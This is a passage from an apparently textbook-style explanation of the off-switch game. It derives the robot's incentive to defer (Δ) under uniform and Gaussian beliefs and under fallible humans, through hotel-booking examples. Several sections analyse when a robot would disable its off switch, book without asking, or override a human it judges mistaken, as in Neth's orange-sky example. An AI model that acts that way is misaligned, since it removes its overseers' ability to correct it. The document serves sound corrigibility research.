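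To count as free, the observation must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. A robot's question could also change the situation. If the hotel were a surprise for Harriet's birthday, proposing it to her would spoil the surprise, and a yes would lead to a booking worth less than U. The payoff table assumes that asking has no such effect.

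The analogy also shows that the incentive depends on what else the robot can find out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised, in which the robot can get the same information elsewhere. The robot may then prefer to disable the switch, get the information and only then decide. In the hotel example, suppose the robot could read a diary in which Harriet had recorded exactly what such a booking would be worth to her. It would book if the value were positive and otherwise drop the hotel. This strategy is worth 18 on average, the same as asking her.

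No such plan can beat deferring to a rational human when asking her doesn't reduce the payoff. The robot can only carry out the action or not, so the highest possible payoff is max(U, 0), and deferring already achieves that. But another source of information can turn a strict preference for deferring into a tie. If asking reduces the payoff at all and reading the diary does not, the robot reads the diary and decides without Harriet.

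### What the proof does not assume

The proof used Harriet's rationality at one step, to show that deferring yields the larger of U and 0. If the robot is certain of U, the result requires this assumption, because any chance that she would give the wrong answer makes deferring worse than acting on what the robot knows. The proof also assumed that the robot values moves by their expected utility. Neth discusses agents that follow other decision rules and sometimes turn down free information.

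The proof did not depend on the shape of the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted their results for bell curves, but Wängberg and colleagues argue that bell curves are often an unnatural assumption and solve the game for arbitrary beliefs. With a rational human, the robot needs only three numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of the good outcomes, and the average value of the bad ones. A belief with just two possible values is enough, such as the desk robot's belief that clearing the papers was worth either +4 or −6. Asking a rational owner is worth 2.8 to that robot, the same as reading the note on the pile, and clearing the papers without asking is worth 1, so Δ is 1.8.

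Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the argument still works if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. The incentive to defer can still be large in that case, because L depends on how bad the bad outcomes are as well as how likely they are. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that a hotel is worth +50 to Harriet, but sees a 1 percent chance that booking it would be worth −1,000 because she needs the money for something urgent. Booking is worth 49.5 − 10 = 39.5 and asking is worth 49.5. The incentive to defer is therefore 10, compared with 8 in the original example, where the robot was only 60 percent sure.

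The belief need not be correct either. *The Veto Variable* lists calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the robot's probabilities match how often things happen, as one condition for the result, and says that the result degrades if the robot is overconfident. With a rational human, overconfidence can shrink Δ to zero but cannot make it negative, because the inequality holds for every belief.

If the robot's belief is mistaken, Δ may be very different from how much Harriet gains, because Δ measures how much better deferring is according to that belief. Suppose the robot believes that hotels of a certain kind are equally likely to be worth anything between −10 and +90 to her, when in fact they are equally likely to be worth anything between −60 and +40. According to its belief, the robot gains only 0.5 by asking. On average, Harriet actually gets 8 if it asks and −10 if it books without asking,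 so her real gain from being asked is 18.

The robot's small Δ is therefore not evidence that the switch is of little use to Harriet. The robot asks because it gives some probability to a bad outcome and asking carries no penalty. If asking had carried a penalty of 1, the robot would have booked, and she would have been worse off by 17 on average than if it had asked.

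## Measuring how the incentive to defer grows with uncertainty

With a rational human, the incentive to defer, Δ, is the smaller of G, the expected gain from good actions, and L, the expected loss from bad ones. To see how Δ changes with the robot's uncertainty, it helps to write it in terms of two averages that are easy to compute for a whole family of beliefs.

### A working formula

The absolute value of a number, written |x|, is its size without the sign. For any x, the larger of x and 0 is half the sum of x and |x|:

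max(x, 0) = ½(x + |x|)

If x is 30, the right side is ½(30 + 30) = 30. If x is −25, it is ½(−25 + 25) = 0.

Deferring to a rational human is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is therefore ½(E[U] + E|U|). The better of acting and switching off is worth max{E[U], 0}, which is ½(E[U] + |E[U]|). When we subtract one from the other, E[U] cancels:

Δ = ½(E|U| − |E[U]|)

The incentive to defer is half the difference between the average absolute value of U and the absolute value of U's average. In the original hotel example, U is uniformly distributed between −40 and +60. Its average absolute value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, and the absolute value of its average is 10, so the incentive is (26 − 10) / 2 = 8, as before.

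The gap arises because good and bad outcomes offset each other when the robot averages U, but not when it averages |U|. If every outcome the robot considers possible has the same sign, the two averages have the same magnitude and Δ is zero.

### Beliefs spread evenly over a range

Suppose the robot's belief about U is uniform, meaning that all values between m − h and m + h are equally likely. The mean is m, and h is half the width of the range. If |m| is at least h, the whole range is on one side of zero and Δ is 0.

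Otherwise, take m to be positive. The bad outcomes fill the stretch from m − h up to 0, which has length h − m. The whole range has length 2h, so the probability of a bad outcome is (h − m)/(2h). The average loss on that stretch is half its length, (h − m)/2. Multiplying the two gives L, and the mirror image of the argument covers a negative m:

Δ = (h − |m|)² / (4h)

The original hotel belief has m = 10 and h = 50, so Δ = 40²/200 = 8. When the robot is 90 percent sure Harriet will like the hotel, m = 40 and h = 50, so Δ = 10²/200 = 0.5. Both values match the earlier results.

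With the mean held at 10, Δ rises from 0 at half-width h = 10 to 1.25 at h = 20, 8 at h = 50 and 20.25 at h = 100. As the range widens, a larger share of it lies below zero, and it extends further below zero. Once the range is very wide, Δ is close to h/4 − |m|/2, so each further unit of half-width adds about a quarter of a unit to Δ.

The formula also appears in risk analysis. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, consider a choice between an option that pays 0 and one that pays 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from −s to s. They calculate that learning θ before choosing is worth s/4 + 1/(4s) − ½. This equals (s − 1)²/(4s), the uniform formula with a mean of 1 and a half-width of s. The results match because, as in the diary example, asking a rational human is worth as much as learning U exactly.

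### Bell-shaped beliefs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for Gaussian beliefs, the familiar bell curves. A mean μ and a standard deviation σ describe such a belief completely. The formula for Δ needs two standard functions:

- φ(z) is the height at z of the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It equals e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) and is highest at z = 0, where it is about 0.399.
- Φ(z) is the area under the same curve to the left of z, or the probability of a value below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(−1) is about 0.159 and Φ(−2) is about 0.023.

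The probability that U and its mean have opposite signs is Φ(−|μ|/σ). For example, if the robot's belief about U has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the action is bad with probability Φ(−1), or 15.9 percent.

To get Δ from the working formula, we need the average size of a Gaussian quantity. Benavoli and colleagues derive it for another purpose, to work out what a message costs when the cost is proportional to the size of the status quo's utility:

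E|U| = μ(1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)) + 2σφ(μ/σ)

For a positive mean, subtracting μ and halving leaves σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ). A negative mean gives the same result with |μ| in place of μ, so for every Gaussian belief

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the subtracted term by comparing the human with lightning. If μ is 10 and σ is 20, Harriet refuses 30.9 percent of bookings. If she refused that many at random, as lightning would, each refusal would lose 10 on average, and the robot would lose 3.09 by asking. But she refuses only the bad bookings, and that selectivity is worth σφ(μ/σ) = 7.04. The difference, 3.96, is Δ.

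The same expression is a standard result for choosing between a Gaussian payoff and zero. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) uses it as a known answer to check a simulation method for estimating the value of information.

Here is how Δ changes with σ when the mean stays at 10:

| σ | Chance that the action is bad | Average loss if it is bad | Δ |
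|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 1.87 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 15.9% | 5.25 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 30.9% | 12.82 | 3.96 |
| 40 | 40.1% | 28.54 | 11.45 |

Each Δ is the product of the two columns before it. Both columns rise with σ, so Δ grows very fast at first. Doubling σ from 5 to 10 multiplies Δ by about 20, while doubling it from 20 to 40 multiplies it by about 3.

### How Δ responds to the mean and the standard deviation

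The pattern holds for every Gaussian belief. Differentiating the formula gives the slope of Δ in each direction:

- If σ rises by a small amount, Δ rises by φ(μ/σ) times that amount.
- If |μ| rises by a small amount, Δ falls by Φ(−|μ|/σ) times that amount.

Both φ and Φ are always positive, so Δ always rises with σ and falls as the mean moves away from zero. Raising the mean by 1 unit makes every hotel 1 unit better for Harriet, so each bad booking loses her 1 unit less. The robot's expected loss from bad bookings therefore shrinks by about the probability that a booking is bad, which is roughly 0.31 when μ = 10 and σ = 20.

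When the mean is zero, Δ = σφ(0), or about 0.4σ, which is the largest Δ for any Gaussian belief with the same σ. The robot then has no reason of its own to prefer acting over switching off, so it gains the most from Harriet's answer.

Dividing the formula by σ leaves an expression that depends only on the ratio of |μ| to σ, so one short table covers all Gaussian beliefs:

| Size of the mean, in standard deviations | Δ, in standard deviations |
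|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.00038 |
| 4 | 0.000007 |

A robot with a mean of +200 and a σ of 100 has the same ratio of mean to σ as one with a mean of +2 and a σ of 1, but its Δ is 100 times as large. A robot with a normally distributed belief is nearly indifferent to the switch when its mean is several standard deviations from zero.

### The paper's plots

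Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show these relationships in a two-panel figure. The left panel plots Δ against σ for several fixed means. Every curve stays at or above zero and falls to zero as σ does. By the formula, the curve for a mean of zero is a straight line with a slope of about 0.4. The other curves are almost flat while σ is small compared with the mean, then bend upward and become nearly parallel to that line.

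The right panel is a contour plot with the mean on one axis and σ on the other. Darker shading marks a larger Δ, and the shading is darkest where the mean is near zero and σ is large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the incentive decreases as the expected utility of the action increases, but this is true only when the mean is positive. When the mean is negative, the robot expects the action to do harm, and raising the mean toward zero increases the incentive.

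The plot is symmetric around a mean of zero, so a robot with a mean of +10 has the same Δ as one with a mean of −10 and the same σ. The Off-Switch Game explains this by the fact that deferring competes with acting when the mean is positive and with switching off when it is negative. That is only part of the reason, because the symmetry also depends on the bell curve itself being symmetric. For example, a lopsided belief with a 10 percent chance of −9 and a 90 percent chance of +1 has a mean of 0. If we raise both values by 1, the mean is +1 and deferring avoids a 10 percent chance of −8, so Δ is 0.8. If we lower both by 1, the mean is −1 and the possible values are −10 and 0, so Δ is 0 because the action can no longer be good.

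### What is left after the robot has learned something

A robot may be uncertain about U for several reasons, and it may resolve some of that uncertainty before it asks. Suppose the hotel's value to Harriet depends on the room and the price, which vary independently. The room contributes a standard deviation of 12 and the price contributes 16. Because the two are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(144 + 256) = 20. With a mean of 10, Δ is 3.96.

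If the robot looks up the price first, it can drop the hotel without Harriet's help when the price is bad enough. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation* works with a payoff of this kind, a sum of independent Gaussian parts, and the value of learning some of the parts follows the same formula, using only the standard deviation of those parts. For the price, σ = 16, so learning it is worth 2.59. Asking Harriet afterward adds the remaining 1.37 of the original 3.96, on average.

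The remaining incentive is an average, and the actual incentive varies by hotel. If the price is excellent, the robot's mean rises far above zero and it has little incentive to ask. If the price brings the mean close to zero, the robot has more incentive to ask than before, even though it is less uncertain. With a mean of 0 and a σ of 12, Δ is 4.79, compared with 3.96 before the robot knew the price.

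### Why more uncertainty does not always mean more deference

A belief with a higher variance does not always give a larger Δ, even when the means are equal. This contradicts what two papers together imply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot has more reason to keep its off switch working when it is less certain about U, and Wängberg and colleagues, describing the original model, use the variance of the robot's belief to measure its uncertainty.

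Compare two hotels, each with a mean of 5:

- The first is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to Harriet. Its variance is 8.3.
- The second has a 10 percent chance of being worth −1 and a 90 percent chance of being worth 17/3, or about 5.67. Its variance is 4.

The robot is certain that the first hotel is not bad for Harriet, so Δ is 0 despite the larger variance. The second might be bad, so Δ is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Δ depends on how much probability lies on the opposite side of zero from the mean, and how far from zero it lies. Variance also includes differences among good outcomes, which don't affect whether she says yes.

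The lesson does hold under the definition of "more uncertain" that the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz gave in 1970, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter use. One belief is more uncertain than another with the same mean if we can produce it by adding random noise to the other, where the noise averages zero at every value. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. It always raises the variance, but a higher variance does not always come from a spread, and for some pairs of beliefs, such as those about the two hotels, neither is a spread of the other.

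Spreading out the robot's belief without changing its mean cannot lower Δ. Suppose we split the probability of one possible value u equally between u − d and u + d. The mean stays the same, so by the working formula Δ changes only if the average of |U| changes. The average of |u − d| and |u + d| is the larger of |u| and |d|, so it is never below |u|. If we split +30 into +20 and +40, the average size is still 30 and Δ stays the same. If we split it into −10 and +70, the average size rises by 10, to 40. Δ rises by half as much, so it increases by 5 times the probability the robot gave to +30. Any other noise that averages zero at each value of u also cannot lower Δ.

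Spreading out a belief therefore raises Δ if some of the probability crosses zero, and otherwise Δ stays the same. Adding Gaussian noise to a Gaussian belief widens it without changing its mean, and always moves some probability across zero. This is why Δ rises strictly with σ in the paper's plots, although for other beliefs Δ may stay level.

### Uncertainty about a fact and uncertainty about U

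Economists had already found that this relationship can fail in other decisions. Plummer (1985), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information*, writes that the idea that information is worth more to somebody who is more uncertain is intuitive but not generally true. Plummer credits the economist J. P. Gould with the first counterexample, in 1974, and with finding that such cases cannot occur when the payoff is linear in the unknown quantity. The off-switch game meets this condition, because the payoff is U for acting and 0 for being off.

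The condition fails easily when the unknown is a fact that U depends on. In Plummer's example, a firm does not know a number that determines how productive its only input will be. Productivity is high if the number is in the middle of its range and low if it is at either end. When Plummer moves probability equally from the middle to both ends, the value of perfect information falls from $11.51 to $6.98. The firm is less sure of the number but surer that productivity will be low, because the probability of low productivity has risen from 80 to 90 percent.

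Another example from Hammitt and Shlyakhter fits the off-switch game directly. One option is again worth 0, and the other is now worth 1 − θ². Suppose the second option is booking Harriet a hotel room, and θ is the difference in degrees between the room's temperature and the one she likes. The booking is good for her if the room is within one degree of that temperature and bad if it is further off. The robot thinks θ is equally likely to be anything from −s to s.

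With s = 2, the booking is good with probability ½, and good bookings are worth ⅔ on average, so G is ⅓. The mean of U is −⅓, so a robot acting alone would drop the hotel, and Δ equals G. With s = 4, the booking is good with probability only ¼, and Δ falls to ⅙. Doubling the robot's uncertainty about the temperature has halved its incentive to ask. This does not contradict the result for spreads, because the mean of U has also dropped, from −⅓ to about −4.3, making the robot more confident that the booking is bad.

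Making the robot less sure of some fact can lower Δ, because the added doubt can move the mean of its belief about U further from zero, and this can outweigh the effect of the wider spread. A designer who wants to raise Δ this way therefore has to check how the belief about U changes.

### How large the incentive can be

The mean and standard deviation do not determine Δ, but they do limit it. The limit follows from the working formula and the fact that a variance is never negative. The variance of |U| is E[U²] − (E|U|)², so (E|U|)² is at most E[U²]. And E[U²] equals μ² + σ² for any belief. The average size of U is therefore at most √(μ² + σ²), and

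Δ ≤ ½(√(μ² + σ²) − |μ|)

The ceiling holds for beliefs of any shape. A belief reaches it only if |U| is constant, so U has two possible values of equal size and opposite sign. For μ = 10 and σ = 20, these values are +22.4, with probability 72 percent, and −22.4, with probability 28 percent.

| σ (mean 10) | Ceiling | Gaussian belief | Uniform belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.07 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
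| 20 | 6.18 | 3.96 | 4.38 |
| 40 | 15.62 | 11.45 | 12.68 |

When σ is small, the Gaussian belief gives a larger Δ than the uniform belief, because its tail extends below zero while the uniform range does not. The uniform belief gives the larger Δ when σ is large.

The ceiling is closely related to an older result by the economist Herbert Scarf. While studying how much inventory a business should hold, he found the largest possible average of the amount by which a quantity exceeds a threshold, given the quantity's mean and standard deviation. *On some semi-parametric estimates for European option prices* (2023) applies Scarf's result to financial options. The holder of an option to buy a share uses it only if the share is worth more than the agreed price, just as Harriet allows a booking only if it is worth more than having the robot off.

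Scarf's quantity could not fall below zero, so his formula shows how a limit on the worst outcome lowers the ceiling on the incentive to defer. For a robot with μ = 10 and σ = 40 that knows no booking can be worth less than −5 to Harriet, the ceiling falls from 15.62 to 4.38. The robot can still be very uncertain about U, but most of that uncertainty has to be about how good the hotel is rather than how bad.

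A small chance of a bad outcome also lowers the ceiling. *Improved Semi-Parametric Bounds for Tail Probability and Expected Loss* (2024) finds the extreme case when the probability of the far side of zero is known as well. It again has just two values, one positive and one negative. If β is the probability that the action is bad and the mean is positive, the result for the off-switch game is

Δ ≤ σ√(β(1 − β)) − μβ

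With μ = 10, σ = 20 and a 1 percent chance of a bad booking, Δ is at most 1.89, which it reaches if the bad booking would be worth about −189 to Harriet. With a 0.01 percent chance, Δ is at most 0.2.

The incentive to defer can be zero even when the standard deviation is large. Suppose a hotel booking has a 1 in 17 chance of being worth 170 to Harriet and is otherwise worth the same to her as having the robot off. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 40, as in the last row of the table, but Δ is 0 because the booking is never worse for her than having the robot off. If we know only that a robot's belief about the booking's value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 40, we can conclude only that its incentive to defer to a rational human is between 0 and 15.62.

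### Reading the size of Δ

Δ has the same units as U. If we measured U in cents instead of dollars, every Δ in the tables would be 100 times as large and no decision would change. A Δ of 8 is large or small only relative to other payoffs in the same problem, such as the 10 that the robot expects from booking the hotel outright.

Δ measures how much expected utility the factors missing from the payoff table, such as human error or a penalty for asking, would have to take away before the robot lost its incentive to defer. It is not the probability that the robot defers, since a robot that maximizes expected utility is as certain to defer to a rational human when Δ is 0.04 as when it is 11.45.

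With a rational human, the incentive to defer, Δ, is never negative, but it can be tiny. If the robot's belief is Gaussian with a mean of 10 and a σ of 2.5, Δ is about 0.00002. That value depends almost entirely on the tail of the bell curve. The shape of the tail is an assumption about events that the robot expects about three times in 100,000 bookings.

Slightly different assumptions can change such a number a lot. If the robot is unsure which of two beliefs with the same mean is right, its Δ is the average of their Δs, weighted by the probability it gives each belief. For example, a robot whose belief has a mean of 10 and a σ of 5 has a Δ of 0.04. If it gives a 10 percent chance to having misjudged its own accuracy, in which case σ is 40, its Δ becomes 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 11.45, or about 1.18, which is nearly 30 times as large.

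Hammitt and Shlyakhter's comparison of 382 forecasts of American energy demand in 1990 with actual demand gives reason to take such doubts seriously. Judged by squared error, perfect information would have been worth 668 times the value implied by a bell curve based on the forecasters' stated ranges. Without the 67 worst misses, it would still have been worth about 15 times as much as implied. Squared error gives extreme misses more weight than Δ does, so these factors do not carry over to the off-switch game, but a robot whose bell curve has the right mean but is too narrow will still underestimate Δ.

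## Allowing for a human who makes mistakes

A rational human allows an action exactly when it is good for her. But real people sometimes misread proposals, answer in a hurry and misjudge what they want. If the robot expects such mistakes, its incentive to defer can be negative.

### A robot that is certain of U

Suppose the robot knows that a hotel is worth +30 to Harriet and expects her to allow the booking with probability 0.95. Booking is worth 30 and asking is worth 28.5, so Δ is −1.5. If it knows that the hotel is worth −20 and expects her to let it through with probability 0.05, asking is worth −1 and switching off is worth 0. When U has only one possible value, the general formula for Δ needs no averaging:

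Δ = −U × (1 − π(U)) if U is zero or more

Δ = U × π(U) if U is negative

Neither line can be positive. For a good action, Δ is zero only if the human is sure to allow it, and for a bad one only if she is sure to stop it. A robot that is certain of U therefore never gains by deferring, and it breaks even only if it trusts her to get this case right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as Corollary 1, which says that if the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. Strictly, she only has to be right about this value of U, so her mistakes about other hotels make no difference.

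Equation 4 in the paper gives these two lines with their conditions swapped. As printed, Δ could never be negative, whatever the human did. This contradicts the corollary, which is correct.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since a robot that knows U exactly has nothing to learn from the human and should prevent her mistakes. That is reasonable if the robot knows U. But the calculation uses only the robot's belief about U, so a robot that is wrongly certain a hotel is worth +30 will also book it without asking.

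### A fixed error rate

The simplest model of an unreliable human has one number, the error rate ε. Whatever the value of U, she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. She then allows good actions with probability 1 − ε and bad ones with probability ε. With G as the expected gain from good actions and L as the expected loss from bad ones, deferring is worth

(1 − ε) × G − ε × L = G − ε × (G + L)

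Deferring to a rational human is worth G, and G + L is the average size of U, E|U|. Her mistakes therefore lower the value of deferring by ε × E|U|, and the values of acting and switching off stay the same. If Δ₀ is the incentive to defer to a rational human, deferring remains optimal as long as

ε ≤ Δ₀ / E|U| = min{G, L} / (G + L)

The table applies this to four beliefs.

| Robot's belief about U | G | L | Highest error rate at which it defers |
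|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60, evenly spread | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to +90, evenly spread | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to +99, evenly spread | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |
| +50 with 99% probability, −1,000 with 1% | 49.5 | 10 | 17% |

Unlike Δ, the threshold doesn't depend on the units of U. It is highest, at 50 percent, when G and L are equal and the robot is indifferent between acting and switching off.

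The second row is an example from Neth, who calls the human's wrong answers misleading signals. The robot might mishear Harriet over a bad connection, or she might be lying, deceiving herself about what she wants, or misleading the robot for strategic reasons. A robot that is 90 percent sure she will like the hotel stops asking once it thinks she gives the wrong signal more than about 1.2 percent of the time.

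Neth anticipates the objection that an error rate above 1 percent is too pessimistic, and replies that the same problem arises at any rate above zero if the robot is confident enough. In the third row, a robot that is 99 percent sure the hotel is good stops deferring if it expects more than about one wrong answer in 10,000. For any ε above zero, however small, the robot can have a belief that allows for both good and bad outcomes but makes L so small that acting without asking is better. So even very rare mistakes remove the guarantee, which holds with a rational human, that the robot has a strict incentive to defer.

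But whether the robot defers depends on the size of the possible gains and losses as well as their probabilities. The robot in the fourth row is also 99 percent sure that the action is good, yet it would defer to a human who is wrong one time in six, because the unlikely bad outcome would be so bad. A robot bypasses a fairly reliable human only if L is small compared with G, whether because bad outcomes are unlikely or because they are mild. If it underestimates how likely or how bad those outcomes are, it may bypass the human when it should defer.

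### Obeying an answer and hearing it

Good's theorem still holds here, because Harriet's answer is informative even if she is wrong 2 percent of the time. But the theorem is about hearing an answer and then choosing, while a robot that defers has to obey the answer. Neth shows that obeying can differ in value from hearing and then choosing when Harriet can make mistakes.

Take the belief from −10 to +90 and an error rate of 2 percent. Obeying is worth 40.5 − 0.02 × 41 = 39.68, which is less than the 40 from booking outright. Hearing the answer is worth exactly 40, because the robot then books whatever Harriet says. To see why, consider what it believes after a no:

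- Harriet likes the hotel and wrongly refuses it with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Such hotels are worth 45 on average.
- She dislikes it and rightly refuses it with probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. Such hotels are worth −5 on average.

Her no greatly raises the robot's probability that she dislikes the hotel, to about 84 percent. But the expected value of booking is still (0.018 × 45 − 0.098 × 5) / 0.116, or about 2.8, so the robot books anyway.

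When the human can make mistakes, obeying her answer is worth as much to the robot as hearing it and then deciding for itself only if the robot would choose to follow either answer. For any robot belief and any human policy, deferring is at least as good as acting if the actions she refuses are worth zero or less on average, and at least as good as switching off if the actions she allows are worth zero or more on average.

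The extreme case is a human who is always wrong. Her answer is as useful to the robot as a rational human's, because the robot can do the opposite. In the original hotel example, with a belief from −40 to +60, doing the opposite is worth 18. Obeying her is worth −8, because she allows every bad booking and stops every good one.

### Whether a robot should obey a human who errs

One response to Neth's example is that the robot is behaving well. If it knows that Harriet sometimes gives the wrong answer, it serves her better by taking that into account. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defend this position. They write that a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

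"Should Robots Be Obedient?" models a human who gives an order in every round and a robot that can follow it or do something else. The robot doesn't know how much she cares about each feature of the available actions, but it learns about this from her orders. The paper proves that a robot that picks the best action according to its average estimate of her preferences never expects to do worse than one that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the human is rational. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot using a simpler estimate also ended up doing better than an obedient one. When the human made more mistakes, its advantage was larger in the long run but took longer to appear, because her orders were less informative.

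These results assume that the robot has the right model of what the human could care about. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the robot's model, it sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, it still did better than an obedient robot, and it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence about the human. If it would have disobeyed many of them, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

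Neth grants that a robot with a reasonable belief is right to ignore a human who is probably mistaken, but points out that the off-switch game was supposed to work without relying on the robot's having a reasonable belief. It was appealing because designers who could not write down the correct reward function wouldn't have to, since the robot would defer anyway. But if the human might err, the robot's deference depends on its prior belief about her preferences, and a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function.

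The robot's prior matters a lot when Harriet can make mistakes. One earlier robot believed hotels were worth between −10 and +90 to her, when they were really worth between −60 and +40. It would still ask a rational Harriet, but if she is wrong 2 percent of the time, it books without asking. She then gets −10 on average, instead of the roughly 7.5 she would get if it asked. Neth's stronger example, borrowed from Russell, is a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident in the plan and doubtful of our answers would carry it out without asking.

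Neth mostly agrees with Milli and colleagues about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether designers should worry more about the human's mistakes or the robot's. Even Milli and colleagues favor obedience when the robot's model of people is poor.

### A human who errs less when more is at stake

A fixed error rate is crude, because it makes Harriet as likely to approve a ruinous booking as a slightly disappointing one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a noisily rational human, who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Her policy is

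π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

β measures how noisy she is. As β approaches 0, she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit, her answers become coin flips. With β = 10, she allows a booking worth +30 with probability 0.95, one worth +5 with probability 0.62, one worth −5 with probability 0.38, and one worth −25 with probability 0.08.

The paper introduces the human who makes mistakes with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about how to drive safely to the school, and the toddler could neither recognize a fault in its driving nor respond sensibly to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. The switch would be worth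 having if the car were much more uncertain about what to do, or if its passenger were a competent adult.

Their second theorem puts this trade-off into a formula. It assumes that the robot's belief is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The formula has two new terms:

- π′ is the slope of the human's policy, meaning how fast the probability that she allows the action rises as U rises. E[π′] is its average over the robot's belief.
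- C is a correction, in which the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. If μ is zero or more, the robot would have acted, so a correction is a press of the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have shut down, so a correction is her permission to go ahead.

### Proving the formula

The proof needs one fact about bell curves, known as Stein's lemma. For a smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast,

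E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)]

To prove the lemma, let p(x) be the height of the bell curve at x. Its slope is p′(x) = −p(x) × (x − μ)/σ², so (x − μ) × p(x) = −σ² × p′(x). Multiplying both sides by f(x) and integrating turns the left side into E[(U − μ) × f(U)]. On the right, integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f and removes the minus sign, and the boundary term vanishes because p falls to zero at both ends. The right side is therefore σ² × E[f′(U)], and moving the term with μ to the right gives the lemma.

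Deferring is worth E[U × π(U)], so putting π in place of f gives

Defer: μ × E[π] + σ² × E[π′]

The next step is to subtract the value of the best alternative:

- If μ is zero or more, the best alternative is acting, which is worth μ. Subtracting it from μ × E[π] leaves −μ × (1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human presses the switch.
- If μ is negative, the best alternative is switching off, which is worth 0. What remains is μ × E[π], or −|μ| × E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she lets the action go ahead.

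In both cases the remainder is −|μ| × Pr(C), which completes the proof. The paper's sketch has the wrong term as the smaller of two for each sign of μ, the same kind of slip as in Equation 4, but its final formula is correct.

### Evidence against interference

If the human's corrections came at random, the robot would expect to lose |μ| × Pr(C), just as it would with a rational human.

The other term, σ² × E[π′], is what the robot gains because her answers depend on U. It is large if the robot has a lot to learn (large σ) and her answers respond strongly to what is good for her. For lightning the slope is zero, so only the loss remains. If she tends to refuse more often as U rises, the average slope E[π′] is negative, and so is Δ. The robot therefore has a strict incentive to defer only if E[π′] is positive.

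For a noisily rational human, the average slope has a simple form:

E[π′] = E[π × (1 − π)] / β

The product π × (1 − π) is never more than ¼, so the evidence is worth at most σ²/(4β). As β grows, this bound approaches zero and Pr(C) approaches ½. With a mean of 10, Δ then approaches −5, the same as when a random event pressed the switch half the time.

The decomposition holds for any belief if the evidence term is written as the covariance of π(U) and U, which is E[U × π(U)] − E[U] × E[π(U)]. The proof uses the bell curve only to turn this covariance into σ² × E[π′]. In the original hotel example with a rational Harriet, the covariance is 18 − 10 × 0.6 = 12 and the interference term is 10 × 0.4 = 4, so Δ is 12 − 4 = 8, as before.

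### Working through the numbers

The averages in the formula have no simple closed form under the paper's S-shaped policy, but they are easier to calculate with a closely related model of the human. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human sees the value of each option through Gaussian noise and picks the one that looks better. If the noise in Harriet's comparison between booking and not booking has a standard deviation of τ, she allows the booking when U plus the noise is above zero, so π(U) = Φ(U/τ). With τ = 10, she allows a booking worth +20 with probability 0.98 and one worth +5 with probability 0.69.

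What she perceives is also Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation s = √(σ² + τ²). The average slope is therefore φ(μ/s)/s, the probability of a correction is Φ(−|μ|/s), and

Δ = (σ²/s) × φ(μ/s) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/s)

If τ is zero, s equals σ and this is the formula for a rational human. The table shows both parts of Δ for a mean of 10.

| σ (mean 10) | Noise in her judgment, τ | Value of the evidence | Loss from interference | Δ |
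|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.42 | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.20 | 2.40 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 0 | 7.04 | 3.09 | 3.96 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.46 | 3.27 | 3.18 |
| 20 | 40 | 3.48 | 4.12 | −0.64 |

With σ = 10 and τ = 10, the robot books without asking. Only 15.9 percent of bookings are bad for Harriet, but she would refuse 24 percent. The bookings she would refuse are worth about +0.8 to her on average, so letting her refuse them would do slightly more harm than good.

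With σ = 20, the robot defers to the same Harriet. She now refuses 33 percent of bookings, which are worth about −9.7 on average. The wider belief puts more probability on bookings with values far from zero, where noise of 10 rarely changes her answer. For this mean and this noise, the robot starts to defer when σ is about 10.7. If τ rises to 40, a robot with σ = 20 no longer defers.

### Two kinds of mistake

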